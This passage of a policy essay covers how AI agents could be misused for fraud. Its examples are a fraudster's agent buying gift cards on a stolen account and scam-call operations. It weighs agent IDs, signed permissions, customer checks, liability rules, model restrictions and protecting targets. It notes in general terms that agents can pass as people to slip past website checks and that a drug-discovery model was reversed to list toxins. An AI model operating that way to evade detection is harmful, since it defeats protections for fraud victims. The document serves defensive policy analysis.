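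The clearest difference is that the FCC can order US phone companies to block a firm's traffic, but no agency can order every website to turn away a particular agent. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes two defenses that websites relied on before 2024. One was robots.txt, a file listing the parts of a site that automated programs should stay out of, though their makers can ignore it. The other was looking for signs of automation, such as requests arriving faster than a person could send them. Agents that operate an ordinary browser show fewer of these signs, and users can give them the cookies that keep a browser logged in.

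### An agent that buys gift cards

Suppose a fraudster has stolen the password to Anna's online store account, which has her credit card saved, and tells an agent to buy $500 of gift cards. The same morning, Ben tells his own agent to buy $500 of gift cards for his staff.

Both agents reach the store over the open internet, and no company along the way has to check who runs them. The payments do pass through a regulated network. Anna's bank can compare the purchase with her usual spending and refuse it, but it can't see what the fraudster told the agent.

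The store sees two customers who have logged in correctly. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for managers, warns that some agents sign their traffic while others work through the customer's own browser and may be impossible to tell from the customer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found that at the end of 2025 only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests to websites. Seven had published stable identifiers that a website could check, and 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Even a signed request would show only which company runs the agent, not whether Anna had agreed to the purchase.

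Anna will probably notice the charge on her statement. US law lets credit card holders dispute unauthorized charges above $50, as Anderljung and Hazell (2023) note in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*. But the fraudster can spend the gift cards within minutes, so a refund only moves the loss from Anna to the bank or the store.

If the fraudster runs an open-weight model privately, no AI company sees the instruction or can refuse it. The store and the bank are the only companies left that could stop the purchase.

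They can't do so by looking at the order, because Ben's is identical. Only Ben wanted the gift cards, so the store has to ask the customer. Loosemore recommends spending caps, a fresh confirmation before anything important, a receipt and a way to undo the action. The store could send a request to the phone number on Anna's account and hold back the gift card codes until she approves. The check would take Ben about a minute, and it works whether a person or an agent placed the order. It fails if a caller has already persuaded Anna to approve the purchase, as an impostor scammer would try to do.

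A store can introduce such limits on its own. Chan and colleagues point out that tools for supervising agents and undoing their actions are useful even if few companies adopt them, whereas an agent's ID helps only if other companies recognize it.

Purchases are a relatively easy case because a bank has to approve the payment and the victim gets a statement. If the fraudster's agent instead opened 500 free email accounts, there would be no payment to refuse and no victim to ask. The email company could limit the number of new accounts or require a phone number for each, but no one would be harmed until the accounts began sending scam messages.

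### Identifiers for agents

Several researchers have proposed something like caller ID for agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested identifiers that link an action to an agent, its user and the companies behind it, with further information attached in an "agent card". Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) developed this idea further in *IDs for AI Systems*. Each running copy of an AI system, such as one user's chat session, would have its own ID, which could include the name of the company running it, past incidents and links to any other agents it had created.

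One of their examples is a scam call operation:

1. A user tells an agent to make scam calls, and it creates several sub-agents, perhaps at different AI companies.
2. Each sub-agent gives its ID to a phone service, which stores the ID with its record of the call.
3. Victims complain, and the phone service reports the calls to the police.
4. The police take the IDs to the AI companies, with a warrant if necessary, and follow the links back to the first agent and its user.

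IDs for AI agents would extend a traceback past the phone companies to the AI companies. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that investigators might reach the same person through internet addresses, so in this case the IDs might only save time. A scammer could also run an agent privately and provide no ID, unless the phone service required one before supplying a line.

Caller ID signatures show another way that IDs for AI agents could fail. Chan and colleagues explain that to trust an ID, a store has to know that nobody altered it, that it came from its claimed author and that it belongs to this particular agent. Existing technology can help with all three. The store must also trust the author, but the paper sets aside that problem and the question of whether the information in the ID is accurate. Lingo's signatures on the fake Biden calls failed for these last reasons, because they were genuine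 but carried the wrong grade.

A certificate that is easy to get may even attract untrustworthy companies. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a firm that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without one. An ID system for agents would therefore need someone to audit the companies that issue IDs and remove the careless ones. The body in charge of caller ID certificates has rarely done this on its own initiative.

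Knowing which agent is making a request also doesn't tell a service what that agent is allowed to do. Flanagan (2026) separates these questions in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* and notes that a service can confirm an agent's authority without learning who granted it. Ben's agent could carry a signed permission to spend up to $500 at one store before Friday. The store could check the permission without knowing Ben's name, and the fraudster's agent couldn't produce a valid permission for Anna's account unless the fraudster could also issue permissions in her name.

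Limited permissions would protect privacy better than a single ID used everywhere. Flanagan gives the example of an agent looking for a flight that suits someone's medical condition and gets them to a job interview their employer doesn't know about. If every website saw the same ID, companies could combine their records and learn about both the condition and the interview. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work within one domain, from global ones, which work across the internet. Local IDs would make it harder for companies to combine records, but also harder for investigators to connect a fraudster's purchases at ten stores. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the user's identity and reveal it only when necessary, such as for legal action.

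Honest users may also have a reason to hide their agents. A store might refuse even harmless agents because they skip its advertisements. Pattison and colleagues describe a legal standard taking shape in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, under which an agent would need permission from both the user and the website. They want agents to identify themselves, but they also want websites to disclose how they treat agents and to restrict them only to prevent concrete harms. If websites use IDs mainly to shut agents out, an honest user has good reason to choose an agent that passes as a person.

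Work on standards has started with easier cases. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a plan for a project on agent identity, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the plan drew more than 600 formal responses. The plan covers agents inside organizations, which control both the agents and the systems they use. It leaves outside agents from untrusted sources, such as the one in Anna's account, for possible later work. The US government hasn't solved even the easier problem for itself. It has no unified way to identify agents across its agencies, according to the intelligence official Doug Cossa (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026).

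### Customer checks by AI and cloud companies

The Straits Times' *'Know Your Agent' will be the new rule of the AI age* (2026) compares checks on agents with the know-your-customer rules that banks follow to prevent money laundering. Anderljung and Hazell propose checks on the people behind the agents. A company that sells access to a model could verify its users and compare their names with lists of known scammers. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, probably already screen customers against a US trade blacklist and could also screen for other likely misusers.

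These checks are most useful when misuse requires a large model or a lot of hardware. An operator who wants to run 10,000 agents at once would probably have to rent computers, but a single agent buying gift cards might need only a laptop. Training a model is also getting cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing power to train in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

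When phone service is sold through resellers, the company that signs a call can know nothing about the caller. AI companies would have to avoid the same problem, because one company may run a model for a second company, which modifies it and sells it to the user. Chan and colleagues mention this arrangement but leave it for later research. The company closest to the user would need to do the check and pass on evidence of it. If it only ticked a box to say it had done the check, the company running the model would have no more evidence than Lingo had.

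### Liability for companies in between

Another option is to make companies pay for some of the harm they could have prevented. Anderljung and Hazell point to the $50 limit on credit card holders' losses, which gives banks a reason to invest in security. This works even if the bank never finds the thief, and the bank has the money to cover the loss. FCC fines on illegal callers have often failed because the callers couldn't be found or couldn't pay.

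It is less clear who should pay when several companies could have acted. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) mentions the principle of the "least cost avoider", which puts responsibility on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. For the gift cards, that might be the store, which could delay sending the codes at almost no cost. The bank would be a better choice if the fraudster used Anna's card at 20 stores, because each store would see only one order. A company that hosted the agent might have seen the fraudster's instructions, while the maker of an open-weight model would have seen nothing.

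Making that last company liable would discourage it from releasing models at all, which would in effect restrict open-weight AI. Strict liability for stores might lead them to refuse every agent that tries to buy gift cards, including Ben's. A rule that made only the easiest company to find pay could also draw the complaint UK banks make about their refund rule.

As a smaller first step, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model to monitor it for misuse and report what they find. They admit that nobody yet understands well how to allocate liability for misuse.

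### Restrict the model or protect the target?

The proposals so far mostly leave a model's abilities unchanged. Some researchers think certain abilities should be restricted, while others would focus mainly on protecting the people and systems that criminals might target.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue for protecting targets because a model may not have the information needed to detect misuse. "Phishing emails are just regular emails", they write, because the malicious part is usually the link or attachment, which the model never sees. To refuse every phishing email, a model would have to refuse to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather improve email scanners and lists of dangerous websites, which work whether a person or an AI wrote the message. The same argument applies to phone scripts about suspicious account activity, and to Ben's and Anna's identical orders.

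The argument is weaker when a company hosts an agent throughout a task, because the host can learn much more from a whole bank scam, like the one Fang and colleagues' agent carried out, than from a single email. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that reviewing an account's past activity is much easier than building safety into a model. They also make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that the best place to intervene varies from case to case and that blanket rules are unhelpful.

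Protecting targets also shifts much of the burden to people who didn't create the risk. Families agree on code words, banks hire fraud staff and stores delay orders. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have a moral duty to bear some of this burden but say there is no legal way to make them. In a later essay, they say one advantage of resilience, their term for the ability to withstand and recover from harm, is that it doesn't impose costs on AI companies.

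Anderljung and Hazell start from the same difficulty, since they also think it would be hard to stop a model from writing targeted phishing emails without hindering honest users. They would restrict an ability when other measures aren't enough, the potential harm is high and the restriction can be targeted. They express the trade-off as a formula:

Misuse-Use Tradeoff = value ratio × targetedness ratio

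The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit of honest use. The targetedness ratio is the share of misuses that a measure catches divided by the share of honest uses it catches by mistake, adjusted for how strongly the measure affects each kind of use. The ratio needs no adjustment if the measure blocks everything it catches.

As an invented example, suppose one gift card order in 1,000 is fraudulent, each fraud does $500 of harm, and each honest order is worth $10 to the buyer. The value ratio is then about 0.05. If the store's confirmation request stops 90% of the frauds and loses 1% of the honest orders, the targetedness ratio is 90. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 4.5, so the store prevents about $4.50 of harm for every dollar of benefit it destroys. If an AI model instead refuses suspicious shopping requests and stops 50% of the frauds but also 20%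 of the honest orders, the result is about 0.13, so the refusals do more harm than good.

The answer changes if each misuse does $50 million of harm. Even the clumsy refusals would then prevent about $12,500 of harm for every dollar of lost benefit. But the calculation still assumes that one request in 1,000 is a misuse. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there are no past cases from which to estimate that rate, the way a store can estimate its fraud rate from past orders.

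Anderljung and Hazell favor restrictions on some AI systems for drug discovery because of the potential for severe harm. In 2021 two researchers reversed a setting in one of these systems so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalizing it. Running on a 2015 MacBook, it listed more than 40,000 toxins in a few hours, some of them predicted to be deadlier than known chemical weapons. Anderljung and Hazell suggest offering such models only through a service that blocks highly toxic results and records who asked for them.

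The example also shows a limit of restricting the model, because the researchers built the system from public data and software that others could use too. Anderljung and Hazell argue that restriction still helps by reducing the number of people who could do harm. They think controls outside AI, such as requiring chemical suppliers to screen orders, probably matter more.

Bernardi and colleagues expect restrictions to weaken as more people become able to build capable models, so they ask what society can do once an ability has spread. They suggest making harmful use harder or riskier, preventing an attempt from succeeding, and limiting the damage if it does. For Anna, these measures might be a more secure login, the confirmation request and a refund. Their election example includes rerunning a vote in extreme cases, as several countries have done.

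This approach doesn't depend on finding every copy of a model, but it is slow. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and they warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond. Some damage could also be permanent. The phone industry has also been slow, with many calls still arriving unsigned more than five years after the first deadline for signing them.

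### Learning from small losses

Fraud at least gives institutions many chances to learn, because scams are frequent and society survives each mistake, painful as it is for the victims. The UK had enough cases to compare losses before and after its refund rule within about a year. A store whose confirmation request doesn't work will find out from next month's losses and can try something else.

A success with phone fraud is weak evidence that the same approach would work against catastrophic misuse, because nobody can improve defenses against a deadly engineered virus by letting a few attacks through and measuring the harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, also by Narayanan and Kapoor, nonetheless recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks.

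In their newer essay, Kapoor and Narayanan explain how this could work without waiting for a disaster. An attacker with dangerous information still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials now. They also propose asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in the defenses. These tests can replace some of the missing experience, though they reveal only the weaknesses the experts think to test.

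Restrictions could give governments time to do this work. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release might give defenders a head start, and Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing powerful models in stages for a similar reason. The main disagreement is over how much a delay would help. Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions provide a few months at most, and that extending the delay would require increasingly intrusive controls on research and open-weight models. A few months could be enough to fix a known software flaw or add a check to DNA orders, but is far too short for a change like call signing, which needed thousands of companies to replace equipment and cooperate. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that governments have so far done little to build resilience, so they could make little progress even with a longer delay.
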